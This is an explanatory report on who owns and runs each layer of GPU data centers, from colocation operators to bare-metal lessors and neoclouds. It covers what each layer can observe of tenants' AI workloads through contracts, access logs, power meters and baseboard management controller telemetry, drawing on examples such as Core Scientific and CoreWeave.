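# What colocation operators, bare-metal lessors and neoclouds can see of their tenants' workloads

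## Who owns and runs what in a GPU data center?

A GPU data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers built around graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and AI developers adopted them because neural networks need enormous amounts of similar arithmetic. Few companies that train AI models on these computers own everything they use. One company may own the land, another may own the servers, and a third may rent the servers and then rent them out again. Each company has its own contract and sees a different part of what goes on, which largely determines who could later say what a given machine was doing and for whom.

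A server is a computer mounted with others in a rack. A typical AI server holds eight GPUs along with ordinary processors, memory and storage. Some newer designs join 72 GPUs across a rack. A cluster is a group of servers that can work on one job together. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) described clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips behind the leading models of that time.

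A cluster needs two networks. The internal one links the GPUs to each other so they can swap intermediate results many times a second. The external one carries data and users' queries in, and finished models and answers out. CoreWeave, a large American company that rents out GPU computing, runs some of its internal network equipment at 800 gigabits per second and sells customers private outside connections of 10, 100 or 400 gigabits per second, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

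Training produces a model. The cluster processes a large body of data in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference uses the finished model to answer queries. A building's design does not determine which of the two happens inside. CoreWeave runs smaller sites near users for inference and larger ones that can take dense training work, but it builds all of them so that customers can switch capacity between training and inference.

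### The layers

The lowest layer is the site owner, which owns the land or the building and may have no part in running the data center. The colocation operator supplies space, power, cooling and connectivity for servers that others own, and it controls the doors, breakers and chillers. It sometimes owns the site itself and otherwise rents it.

A bare-metal lessor owns the servers, rents them out as whole physical machines, and leaves the operating system to the tenant. A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out GPU computing, either as bare metal or as a managed cluster, in which the neocloud's software coordinates the machines and assigns jobs to them. It usually owns its servers and rents the building they are in.

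A reseller is a tenant that rents out its capacity to someone else. It may own no hardware and hold only a contract for the capacity. The end user is the party whose staff or software run the workload (the computation). The end user may have a sponsor, a party that directs the run and ultimately pays for it.

### A chain in company filings

Core Scientific began as a bitcoin miner and now operates eleven facilities in seven US states. The filings site edgar.tools summarizes its business as licensing data center capacity, delivering power, and operating, maintaining and securing the facilities. The company also owns some of the land. Core Scientific (2026) reported in May that it had bought land and power in Hunt County, Texas, for about $233 million. At a site like that, one company fills the bottom two layers.

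Core Scientific's main AI tenant is CoreWeave. By early March 2026, Core Scientific had switched on about 350 megawatts (MW) under its CoreWeave contract and expected to deliver about 590 MW by early 2027. CoreWeave buys the servers, installs them in halls like these and sells access to them. At the end of 2025 it was operating 43 data centers with more than 850 MW of active power. CoreWeave tells its investors that it does not control the operation of the third-party facilities it leases or licenses. Whether it controls the backup generators and fuel tanks depends on the lease and on how many tenants share the building.

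Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, even though it runs Azure, one of the world's largest clouds. The investment firm Activant Capital traces the relationship to mid-2023, when Azure was short of GPUs and Microsoft signed a multibillion-dollar deal with CoreWeave for more. This made Microsoft a tenant with customers of its own, including OpenAI. Heim and colleagues cite the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI as an example of how closely AI developers and large clouds are tied.

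The chain therefore runs from Core Scientific to CoreWeave to Microsoft to whoever was using Azure. Each link is documented, but together they don't establish the history of any one run, because a customer's share of company-wide revenue doesn't show which of CoreWeave's dozens of buildings that customer used.

In 2025 OpenAI also became a direct customer of CoreWeave, signing an agreement worth up to about $6.5 billion through May 2031. CoreWeave's accounts list OpenAI as the customer when it rents directly, but would list Microsoft if OpenAI used the same servers through Azure, even if the GPUs were doing the same work.

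In 2025, CoreWeave planned to buy its data center host, Core Scientific, in an all-stock deal that would close that autumn or winter, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific gives an AI roadmap* (2025). The acquisition was off by November, but work to bring capacity online for CoreWeave continued, according to Structure Research's *Core Scientific reports 3Q25 results* (2025). The deal would have given one company both the building's power readings and the servers' own records, which remain split between two companies linked by a contract.

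The arrangement has grown quickly since. Core Scientific's colocation revenue reached $215.4 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than in the second, and it was billing for 485 MW, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). Ehsan (2026), in *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining*, put the share of revenue from AI customers at about 92%, with one dominant tenant. That tenant may become less dominant, because in July Core Scientific (2026) announced 15-year agreements for about 530 MW across five sites under a partnership with the chipmaker AMD. Those agreements and the 590 MW for CoreWeave make up roughly all of the 1,100 MW that Core Scientific then counted as leased.

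### Lenders and chip suppliers

Lenders are outside the chain but learn a lot about customer contracts. CoreWeave finances most of its infrastructure with debt tied to particular assets and supported by take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. A lender that relies on such a contract for repayment needs to know who signed it, how much it is worth and when it ends, but has little reason to ask what the GPUs compute.

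Customers have become a source of funds too. They advanced CoreWeave $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). CoreWeave in turn helps fund its landlord, Core Scientific, covering $129.9 million of the $389.2 million that Core Scientific spent on construction and equipment in the first quarter of 2026. These payments can leave records linking the companies well before the first server starts up, but the records don't show what later ran on the capacity.

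Chip suppliers know what hardware an operator buys. CoreWeave buys components by individual purchase order, and its three largest suppliers accounted for 23%, 20% and 17% of its purchases in 2025. A purchase order identifies the buyer, parts, quantity and delivery details, but it need not identify the tenant who will use the hardware. NVIDIA may still have some idea who the tenants are, since it supplied all of CoreWeave's GPUs as of the end of 2025 and CoreWeave's customers had specified NVIDIA GPUs in their contracts.

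Chipmakers can also be customers or contract partners of data center companies. In September 2025, NVIDIA agreed to buy CoreWeave capacity that other customers leave unused through April 2032, and AMD has agreements with Core Scientific that involve buildings and power. These roles give the chipmakers contracts and records that they would not have if they only sold chips.

### One firm in several layers

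The layers are roles, and a company can play more than one at once. The note *Segment Reporting* in Core Scientific's accounts separates mining bitcoin on its own machines, hosting other people's mining, and colocation. When Core Scientific mines for itself, it supplies the building, owns the computers and runs the workload. In colocation, it supplies only the building and its supporting infrastructure.

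Big technology companies often train their own models on their own servers in their own buildings. Heim and colleagues include such firms in their proposals for regulating compute providers (their term for anyone who makes computing power available for AI), and argue that a firm should not escape oversight by labeling its use as internal. Oversight is also difficult in practice because a company has no need to invoice itself or check its own identity, so some of the paperwork that separate companies would produce may never exist.

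CoreWeave has begun developing its own data center through a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey. It also plans to offer its cloud software outside its own data centers, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025*. In a cluster set up that way, one company's software could assign jobs to servers that another company owns.

### How the line of control moves

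In colocation, the operator's control ends roughly at the power feed and the network cable. The tenant brings its own servers and runs everything on them.

On bare metal, the lessor owns the server, and the tenant controls the operating system and what runs on it. The lessor normally keeps control of the separate management hardware, mainly the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer inside the server that lets the lessor monitor and restart the machine without going through the operating system. Readings taken through this hardware are called out-of-band. Readings taken through the server's own operating system are called in-band, and on bare metal the tenant controls them. Ordinary cloud servers often also have a hypervisor, a layer that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and that the provider controls. Bare metal lacks this layer, so the provider can't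 see what it could have seen from there.

In a managed cluster, the provider rather than the tenant runs the software that assigns work to machines. This is commonly Kubernetes, which starts and supervises programs across many servers, or Slurm, which queues jobs and assigns them to servers. The tenant still supplies the code and data, but has to request machines through the provider's software.

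| Part of the system | Colocation | Bare metal | Managed cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, cooling | Colocation operator | Colocation operator | Colocation operator |
| Servers and GPUs | Tenant | Lessor | Neocloud |
| BMC | Tenant | Lessor | Neocloud |
| Operating system | Tenant | Tenant | Neocloud, often jointly with the tenant |
| Job scheduler | Tenant | Tenant | Neocloud, often jointly with the tenant |
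| Code, data, weights | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |

Real products can fit more than one of these columns. CoreWeave sells a managed Kubernetes service that runs on bare metal, with no hypervisor underneath. It keeps tenants apart with data processing units, separate processors that take over networking and security tasks from the server. The label "bare metal" is therefore not enough to determine how much the provider can see, which also depends on who runs the scheduler.

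A provider may also run the software that tenants use to track their training runs. In 2025 CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, whose tools let researchers track experiments and monitor models. When a tenant uses the hosted version of such a tool, the tenant's own code sends measurements from inside the training process to the provider's systems. Another tenant on identical servers might send no such measurements.

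### Content, metadata and three tests

Content means the code, the data and the model weights. Metadata, such as the number of GPUs used, the start time and the power drawn, describes the computation without revealing its content. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use the billing information and basic technical data it already has to tell large-scale training from inference and to work out how much computing a job consumed. Finding out what kind of data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation, requires access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield code and data from the machine's operator while they are in use, might eventually let customers prove such things without giving that access.

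This argument for feasibility rests on a simplification. The paper's diagram shows a single compute provider between the AI company and the regulator, and the paper deliberately uses the legal entity rather than the building as its unit of analysis. In the chain above, three companies could fill that position. Core Scientific measures the electricity, CoreWeave has the machines, and Microsoft knows which of its customers it has assigned to them. Different companies may therefore hold the billing information and technical data that the argument combines, and none of them has an obvious commercial reason to pool them.

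Whether the operator of a layer could be a useful witness depends on whether it can technically see the thing in question, whether its contract and the law allow it to look, and whether it keeps a record. An operator may meet some of these conditions but not others.

Electricity at a colocation site passes all three tests. The operator delivers the power and, at Core Scientific, bills for it. In the second quarter of 2026, Core Scientific reported $98.8 million in license fees and a further $35.1 million in power fees passed through to the customer at cost. The contract requires somebody to work out the charge, and the accounts record the total. But only someone who knows the tariff can work out the energy used from that total, and a quarterly figure doesn't show on which days the load rose. The megawatts that the company reports as "billing" are the capacity it charges for, whether or not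 a tenant is drawing that much power.

The second test depends on documents that outsiders seldom see. Some sharing between layers is routine. CoreWeave's agreements with its data center providers cover certain data, equipment and utilities information that it needs to run its service, and it works with them to track power usage effectiveness, the ratio of all the energy a facility uses to the energy that reaches the computers. Neither arrangement implies that the providers may inspect CoreWeave's traffic or that CoreWeave may open its customers' files. An engineer may be able to read something without being permitted to. The law can protect a customer's secrets, but it can also require a provider to find out who the customer is.

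The result of the third test depends largely on how soon someone asks. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability*, a guide for companies that build AI data centers, recommends collecting event logs, metrics such as GPU utilization, and traces that follow a request through the system. Timestamps and resource identifiers tie these signals to a tenant. The design keeps the signals in fast storage for one to two weeks, then in a cheaper archive for months to years. The system filters and samples the signals before storing them, so the archive can hold less than the instruments originally reported. Operators can also choose not to follow the guide.

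It also matters who holds copies of the audit records. CoreWeave offers its customers audit histories and streams the signals into security systems that they can host on any cloud. If the neocloud's copy has expired, an investigator might still find one with the tenant, who could have good reasons not to hand it over.

### What was run, on whose account, and for whom

These records help answer three separate questions. The first is what was run, for instance a training job on 8,000 GPUs for six weeks. Telemetry and scheduler logs can show this, and they are best at the layers close to the machines. The second is whose account it ran on. Contracts and invoices show this fairly well, but a take-or-pay invoice proves only that a customer reserved capacity, not that the customer used it or that anything ran at all. An invoice for on-demand use tracks actual consumption more closely.

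The third question, for whom, is the hardest, and its answer is easily confused with the answer to the second. In a hypothetical case, a drug company pays a consultancy to train a model that predicts how proteins bind. The consultancy rents a cluster from a reseller, which rents it from a neocloud. The neocloud's books list the reseller as the tenant. The end user is the consultancy, whose engineers submit the jobs. The sponsor is the drug company, which chose the goal and is paying for everything, but whose name might appear nowhere in the data center.

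The neocloud in this case could have perfect records of its own dealings, including the minute the run began and the account to charge, and still name the wrong company if asked who was behind the run. The reseller might know the consultancy, though perhaps only by an email address and a payment card. Only the consultancy is certain to know its client, and its evidence would be an ordinary services contract that doesn't mention GPUs or the data center.

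## What can the colocation operator see from the building?

A colocation operator keeps records of the electricity, heat, people, crates and cables that enter and leave its building. From these records it can usually tell that a tenant has installed a large GPU cluster, estimate its size fairly well, and see when it was drawing a lot of power, but it can rarely tell what the cluster computed.

### The contract

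Operators usually provide space in a shared data center under a license, which permits the customer to use it. For example, Verizon's *Equinix Colocation Resale* (2024), its terms for reselling space from the colocation operator Equinix, has a clause headed "This is not a Lease." For a whole building, operators more often use a lease, which gives the tenant rights over the property. Both licenses and leases identify the legal entity that pays, the space, the term and the amount of power.

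11:11 Systems' *Colocation Service Terms* (2023) reserve a set number of kilowatts of power across a group of cabinets and make the customer responsible for its peak draw. The operator has to meter each customer's circuits to enforce such a limit, even where it doesn't bill by the kilowatt-hour.

An operator can learn some of a customer's background from a credit check. Before building for one customer, it wants to see the customer's accounts and may want a parent company to guarantee the rent, which would put the parent's name on file. But the check covers the company that signs the contract, which may not be the one using the space. The server maker Supermicro signed a ten-year agreement for 21 MW at a Prime Data Centers building in Vernon, California, which it expected to cost about $600 million, and sublicensed the space and power to the cloud company Lambda, according to Data Center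 Dynamics' *Supermicro leases 21MW at Prime Data Centers facility*.

Lease negotiations can also reveal the hardware. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease* (2026) describes a 15-year lease of a Texas facility designed for tens of thousands of AMD GPUs. The landlord of such a site knows who makes the chips before the first server arrives. The law firm describes the purpose only as large-scale training and inference, which covers nearly all uses of an AI cluster.

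### People, deliveries and repairs

Anyone who wants physical access to a server must first pass the building's access controls. Global Switch's *Customer Services Handbook* (2024) requires anyone with a permanent or visitor card for the company's Amsterdam site to complete a site induction. Law Insider's *Colocation Area Security Sample Clauses* reproduces an Equinix clause that lists visitor authorization through the customer's administrators, mantraps (small lobbies whose two doors don't open together), card and biometric readers, locking cabinets and video monitoring.

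The building's access systems record who went through which door and when. A sub-tenant's engineers also need to get in, so they may appear in the log even though their company doesn't appear on the invoices.

The door log is better evidence of installation than of use. A few weeks of visits by cabling crews and a server vendor's engineers suggest that somebody is building a cluster. Once it works, the people who train models on it can work remotely and may never visit, so most of the names in the log belong to technicians.

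How long operators keep these records depends on what they are for. They must keep contracts and invoices for accounting and tax. In its terms with Transport for London, Equinix commits to annual audits and certifications such as ISO 27001, a security standard. An auditor who tests door controls will want samples of past entries, so operators probably keep badge logs for at least one audit cycle. Camera footage takes far more storage, and operators usually overwrite it much sooner, which can leave a log entry with no footage to show who carried the badge.

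An operator can identify tenants' equipment from deliveries. A loading dock record typically gives the sender, carrier, date and number of crates, and the labels on the servers give models and serial numbers. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* advises companies that only host tenants' GPUs to also confirm the chips' export classification and license, review the exporter's filing, and find out who owns and uses the chips. This is a law firm's advice on what an operator could reasonably ask for, and many operators may have much less on file. Delivery records also don't establish what is installed now, since a tenant can move servers out again or leave them in their crates for months.

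Some tenants pay the operator's technicians to work on their machines, a service known as remote hands. Another edition of Verizon's *Equinix Colocation Resale* describes Equinix's version, Smart Hands, as covering management, installation and troubleshooting of the customer's equipment. A ticket to replace a failed GPU could record the rack, the part, its serial number and the time. It might also include the tenant's description of the fault, for instance that a server had dropped out of a training job. Such a description is one of the few ways the operator might learn about the workload itself. Tenants with their own technicians on site don't create these tickets.

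### Cables

A cross-connect is a cable that the operator runs from one customer's equipment to a carrier or to another customer. The order has to specify both ends, so the operator can see which network carries the tenant's data and sometimes which cloud or storage company the tenant exchanges data with. Verizon lists connections between Equinix buildings in the same metropolitan area at 1, 10 or 100 gigabits per second. It also lists dark fiber, which the customer lights with its own equipment.

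The operator can normally see a tenant's cables but not the traffic on them. A plain cross-connect doesn't pass through any switch or router that the operator controls, so the operator has no equipment on the link to count or read packets. Someone could splice in a tap, but the tenant has probably encrypted whatever leaves the building. But if the tenant buys internet access or a switched connection from the operator, the operator's own equipment carries the data and can usually report volumes, times and addresses.

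The cable's capacity is a poor guide to the size of the work because most of a training run's traffic stays on the internal network. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center in which each GPU has 800 gigabits per second of internal bandwidth and 200 for everything else. Finished models are small by comparison, and a terabyte of weights would cross a single 100-gigabit connection in about 80 seconds at full speed.

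### Why physical access does not give the operator a login

A technician can cut the power to a tenant's server or pull out a drive, but cannot see what the server is running. Logging in to the operating system requires a password or cryptographic key that only the tenant's administrators hold. The baseboard management controller (BMC) could give a remote view of the machine, but in colocation the tenant controls that too. Restarting the server from a USB stick would bypass the login, but it would also stop the job and alert the tenant, and a careful tenant will have encrypted the disks.

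The main exception is when a tenant asks for help. Equinix's *IBX Policies* (IBX is the company's name for its data centers) cover Smart Hands requests that involve remote console access. A technician who connects a console for a customer may see whatever is on the screen.

Contracts can make a similar distinction. Logix's *Product Supplement* (2019), for example, treats remote hands as a service separate from the license to use the space. Contracts can also let auditors inspect the operator's building on the tenant's behalf. The Transport for London terms define an auditor of an Equinix site as the customer, the customer's outside auditors, or a regulator with authority over the customer.

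Finding out whether an operator may inspect a tenant's equipment can mean reading several documents. Equinix's *Universal Terms Framework* divides the agreement into universal, country and supplemental terms, product descriptions and policies. Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* applies to anyone who uses or accesses its services, which would include a sub-tenant, but a rule against misuse doesn't give the operator a way to detect it. Greenberg Traurig advises hosts to write into their contracts the right to audit tenants and to end the lease if a tenant breaks US law, which suggests that hosts can't count on having those rights otherwise.

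### From 18 megawatts to a number of GPUs

Power is the operator's best evidence of scale, and the US government also uses it to judge scale. Its guidance on diverted chips recommends extra scrutiny of data centers that can run 10 MW or more of servers with advanced chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The guidance also treats it as a warning sign if a data center does not confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the chips.

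Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of Singapore's Megaspeed, rented 18 MW from the operator DayOne, which is ending the contracts amid a chip-smuggling controversy, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026). The calculation below uses this real lease with hypothetical hardware to show how much can be inferred from a power figure.

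Suppose first that all 18 MW reach the servers and that each server has eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The manufacturer rates such a server at 10.2 kW, so 18 MW could power 1,764 of them, or 14,112 GPUs. That rating is cautious. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the same type of server peaked at 8.4 kW while training. A tenant relying on that figure could fit 2,142 servers, or 17,136 GPUs.

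Newer hardware gives a much lower count. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of power problems, puts NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a 72-GPU rack, at 190 to 230 kW. The same 18 MW would run 78 to 94 of these racks, or 5,616 to 6,768 GPUs.

The next adjustment, for cooling, is unnecessary if the 18 MW covers only the tenant's equipment. But some leases quote power for the whole facility, as TensorWave's does with its 222 MW of "total facility power". Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta planned 2.7 MW for computing equipment and 0.3 MW for cooling on each main switchboard, a split of 90 to 10. They also found that uneven placement of racks left 5 to 10% of the power stranded, so no equipment could use it. A tenant that is still moving in could leave far more unused.

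| How the 18 MW divides up | Power left for servers | H100 GPUs | Vera Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it goes to servers | 18.0 MW | 14,100 | 5,600–6,800 |
| 10% goes to cooling | 16.2 MW | 12,700 | 5,000–6,100 |
| 10% goes to cooling and 10% of the rest is unused | 14.6 MW | 11,400 | 4,500–5,500 |
| 10% goes to cooling and half of the rest is unused | 8.1 MW | 6,400 | 2,500–3,000 |

The table leaves out network switches, storage and ordinary processors, which Meta's planning figures include. For a 150 MW site, Meta's planners allowed 108,000 H100s, which scales down to about 13,000 for 18 MW. With GB200s, a later NVIDIA chip, they allowed 86,000 at 960 watts each or 74,000 at the full 1,200 watts. Meta installed about 83,000, which scales down to roughly 10,000 for 18 MW. These ratios are probably a better guide than the server ratings, although they come from one company that designs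 its own racks and works hard to fill its power budget.

A common shortcut is to divide by the chip's own power rating, which is 700 watts for an H100. For 18 MW, this gives 25,700 GPUs, nearly double the count from the server rating, because it leaves out the power used by everything around the chip. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) describes meters across an entire research data center, from servers and storage to the building's power supply. For inference there, GPU readings alone understated the true consumption by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

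The operator can narrow the range by counting racks. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) gives 7 to 10 kW for an ordinary rack and 30 to 100 kW for an AI rack. An H100 rack in Meta's layout holds 16 GPUs and has a budget of 17.7 kW, which falls between those bands, so power per rack can mislead on its own, but it is informative alongside total power. About a thousand racks sharing 18 MW would fit H100s in that layout, while 80 or 90 racks would suggest something like Vera Rubin.

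Chip generation matters more than the exact number of chips for judging what a tenant could train. In Meta's projections, a GB200 site would train models 1.9 times as fast as an H100 site with the same power, even with fewer GPUs.

### What the meters record

Electricity reaches the racks through a series of panels, and a meter can be installed at each level. At the Meta site, a main switchboard handles about 3 MW and feeds smaller switchboards, which feed power panels rated at up to 197.5 kW. One of these panels could supply four GB200 racks, so one reading there would cover up to 144 GPUs. Meta's system can read the most important electrical equipment as often as every three seconds.

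Meta owns the building and everything in it, but a colocation operator usually owns the panels and not the servers' power supplies, so it may have no readings from the racks. Vercellino and colleagues say that colocation sites often have limited visibility of power use at the rack or server level. The operator may not lose much accuracy without rack readings. Ardestani and colleagues compared the racks' own readings with those from an oscilloscope and the panel meters, and found that the racks' readings were consistently too high.

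Cooling data largely repeats the power data, because nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. Some operators could still tie cooling data to individual tenants. *A Multi-Head Attention Approach for SLA Compliance Monitoring in Data Centers* (2026) trains a separate model for each colocation customer on past power, temperature and humidity to predict when the operator will break its service guarantees. Total cooling power is harder to interpret because it also follows the weather. On one Meta switchboard, cooling power rose in summer and at times exceeded the planned amount.

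Most building records don't show the regular power swings of a large training run. The GPUs alternate between computing together and pausing to exchange results, and their power falls during each pause. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measured swings that repeat from once a second to once every tens of seconds. Averaging power over τ seconds shrinks a cycle that repeats f times a second to |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)| of its original size. For a once-a-second cycle and a five-minute average, that is at most about a thousandth. A 10 MW swing would show up as roughly 10 kW at most, too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

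Somewhat faster readings don't solve the problem. In simulations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) found that a meter needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, to follow the rhythm. Commercial rack meters can be much slower. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neocloud Nebius supplied readings at one-minute and 20-second intervals for an experiment in London.

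Slow readings preserve long changes in load, but these are easy to misread. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses records from a cluster of 224 servers, each with two older NVIDIA V100 GPUs. The records combine each GPU's power, measured every tenth of a second, with the scheduler's log of when jobs began and ended. Changes in the number of GPUs assigned to jobs explained only 31% of the variance in five-minute power changes. The rest came from changes within jobs already running. An operator who assumed that every step in the power chart was a job starting or stopping would often be wrong, although a single run that filled the hall would produce a much clearer step than this cluster's many smaller jobs.

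On the building's meter, a cluster reducing its power at the grid's request could also look like a large job ending. In the London experiment, Williams and colleagues ran a mix of training and batch inference for five days on 96 GPUs in a 130 kW cluster while power-grid partners sent requests to reduce demand. In one test, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds, using software that can slow GPUs down and delay less urgent jobs.

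Power readings also understate how full a site is. Vercellino and colleagues measured the power draw of H100 servers ten times a second during fine-tuning, image-model training and inference. They used the fine-tuning and training profiles to simulate a year at a 10 MW colocation site, in one-minute steps. Even with every server busy, the simulated site peaked at about 7.3 MW. If the same ratio held for the 18 MW lease, a full hall of H100s would peak near 13 MW. An estimate based on that peak and the servers' rated power would be about 10,300 GPUs instead of 14,100. The result depends on the workloads they chose, none of which ran the servers steadily at their limit.

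Companies are also smoothing swings in power use to protect the grid and their own equipment. Meta tested software that gives GPUs filler calculations during pauses in training. On a cluster spanning the whole site, it removed the training pulses from the power record and slowed the real work by less than 3%. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes smoothing power use with a rack power supply that spreads millisecond changes over 30 seconds or more. With either method, even a fast meter at the building's supply could miss the rhythm of a training run, even if the run's operator wasn't trying to hide it.

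A five-minute record still shows how much energy a tenant used, on which days its load rose or fell, and any long shutdown. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that training resembles a large, fairly steady industrial load at hourly resolution. Six weeks of steady high draw followed by a sharp fall could come from one long training run, or from a busy inference service that the tenant then moved elsewhere.

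### Sharing a hall or leasing a whole building

The operator's records of people and connections are most complete in a shared hall, where it runs the doors, cameras and cable routes for everyone. Power use is harder to attribute to individual tenants, because a main switchboard may feed several of them and only meters further downstream can separate their loads. Supermicro took 21 of the Vernon building's 33 MW, so a reading for the whole building could include up to 12 MW of other customers' load.

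When one tenant leases a whole building, it uses all of the building's power. The AI cloud company Nscale leased all 234 MW of a campus in Barstow, Texas, for ten years, according to Davis Polk's *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale*. The lease is triple net, which normally means the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as the rent. Such a tenant may also hire the guards, run the cameras and read the panel meters itself. The landlord could then have little more than the lease and the reading at the main supply. If the tenant buys its own electricity, the utility may be the only outside company with that reading. An investigator would have to ask the tenant for the door logs.

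## What can a bare-metal lessor see after handing over the server?

A bare-metal lessor owns the servers it rents out, so it can measure things that a colocation operator can't, such as the power draw of a single GPU or the traffic through one server's network port. When the tenant takes over the operating system, the lessor loses the easiest way to see which programs are running. It can still gather information in several ways that don't depend on the operating system, and it has the paperwork from before and after the rental.

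One of the most detailed public descriptions of these channels is in NVIDIA (2026), which lists the requirements NVIDIA sets for the cloud partners that supply GPU capacity for DGX Cloud, its own cloud service. NVIDIA publishes the list as a reference for the industry. It tests partners on some of the requirements and lets them grade themselves on others, so the list is better evidence of what a large customer asks for than of what every lessor does.

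### Order and installation

The lessor learns most about its customer when it takes the order. According to *Bare Metal GPUs Limits*, from the American cloud company DigitalOcean, customers must order its eight-GPU servers through the sales team rather than online, which would normally leave a named contact on file. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, puts a "View Order" link next to each bare-metal server in its customer portal, so someone can trace a machine to its order. The order names the buyer, who may be a reseller.

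The lessor tests a cluster before handing it over. NVIDIA wants partners to run its benchmark workloads on every block of hardware, for example 512 GPUs, and to come within 5% of its performance target. A lessor that saves the power and traffic readings from these known workloads could later compare them with readings from the tenant's workloads on the same machines.

To install an operating system, the lessor usually starts the server from an image, a ready-made copy of a system disk. Cisco's guide to one of its GPU servers describes two ways to do this. The baseboard management controller (BMC) can present the image as if it were a disk plugged into the server, or the server can fetch the image over the network. Software that automates the job needs access to every server's BMC. vCluster's software, for example, requires each BMC's address and login credentials.

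NVIDIA's partners must let tenants supply their own images. The lessor's system stores each of these images before a server starts from it, so the lessor could open an unencrypted one and see what software it contains. Tenants also submit startup settings, which the lessor's system passes to the server at first boot. These settings commonly include the public keys of the people who may log in, and a key often ends with a label giving its owner's user name and computer name. If a reseller's customer wrote the settings, that label might be one of the few traces the lessor has of the end user's staff.

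### Handover

At handover the tenant gets administrator rights, so it can delete the lessor's accounts and remove any monitoring program that came with the lessor's image. The lessor keeps control of the BMC. DigitalOcean doesn't give tenants direct access to it through IPMI, the older standard for communicating with BMCs. NVIDIA requires partners to turn IPMI off, use the newer Redfish standard over an encrypted connection, and isolate the BMCs from every network tenants can reach.

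The BMC lets the lessor switch the server on and off, view its console, attach installation disks, read its sensors and update its firmware, as Qumulo's *Configuring Out-of-Band Management* describes. It doesn't give the lessor a password for the tenant's operating system. The lessor could restart the server from its own image without sending anyone to the building, but this has the same drawbacks as a colocation technician booting it from a USB stick. At one of NVIDIA's partners, high-risk staff actions also require two people, and the partner has to log both identities.

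The console can reveal more than the sensors. It carries the text that would appear on a screen attached to the server, mainly startup messages, system errors and login prompts. The cloud company Gcore offers tenants a browser console for servers they can't reach over the network. NVIDIA wants its partners to keep console output for at least one day and preferably 30. When Linux stops a program for using too much memory, it may print the program's name to the console, where the lessor could read it without logging in. The tenant can turn most of these messages off.

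### GPU readings with and without the tenant's help

The BMC can supply GPU readings without any software on the tenant's system. NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, a guide to reading and controlling power in its DGX servers, lists what each generation reports. For H100 and H200 servers, the list includes the average power of each GPU and processor, the limits on that power, and the total for the server. For B200 and GB200 servers, it includes each GPU's temperature, its power at that moment and the total energy it has used. A lessor that rarely checks the energy total can still use it to calculate average power. For example, a rise of 16.8 kilowatt-hours in a day means the GPU averaged 700 watts.

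The same guide describes power profiles, settings that adjust a GPU's power behavior for particular types of workload. On B200 and GB200 servers, the BMC reports which profiles are active. An active profile could hint at the tenant's workload, but it doesn't measure what the GPU is running, and many GPUs may have no profile switched on.

Some BMCs report on the rest of the server in detail. NVIDIA's manual for Mission Control, its software for running AI data centers, lists readings for GB200 systems that include the voltage of each GPU, the power its memory uses, the state of the NVLink connections between GPUs, and how busy each of a processor's 72 cores is. The list can change with the hardware and firmware, according to the manual. For Dell servers, *Transform Datacenter Analytics with iDRAC9 Telemetry Streaming* also lists memory bandwidth, input and output activity, and serial console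 messages. Dell's BMCs can send these readings to another system continuously, without the lessor requesting each one.

In-band readings come through the GPU driver, the software that lets the operating system use the GPU. The driver comes with the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which NVIDIA says reports clock speeds and the programs running on each GPU, with each program's name, ID number and share of the GPU's memory. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), another NVIDIA tool, gathers readings across many servers. Omnia, a cluster-management toolkit, collects them every 10 seconds by default, according to its *DCGM Metrics* documentation. That documentation defines utilization as the percentage of time in which the GPU was executing at least one piece of code, so a GPU can show 100% while much of it is idle.

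On bare metal, the tenant controls the driver, so the lessor gets NVML or DCGM readings only if the tenant runs a program that sends them. NVIDIA asks its partners to monitor their equipment's health without putting such programs inside tenant workloads or relying on the tenant's scheduler.

| Reading | Out-of-band, through the BMC | In-band, through the driver or operating system |
|---|---|---|
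| GPU power and temperature | Yes | Yes |
| GPU utilization | Depends on hardware and firmware | Yes |
| Activity of each processor core | On some servers, including GB200 | Yes |
| GPU memory used by each program | No | Yes |
| Names of running programs | No, apart from stray console messages | Yes |
| Software needed on the tenant's system | No | Yes |

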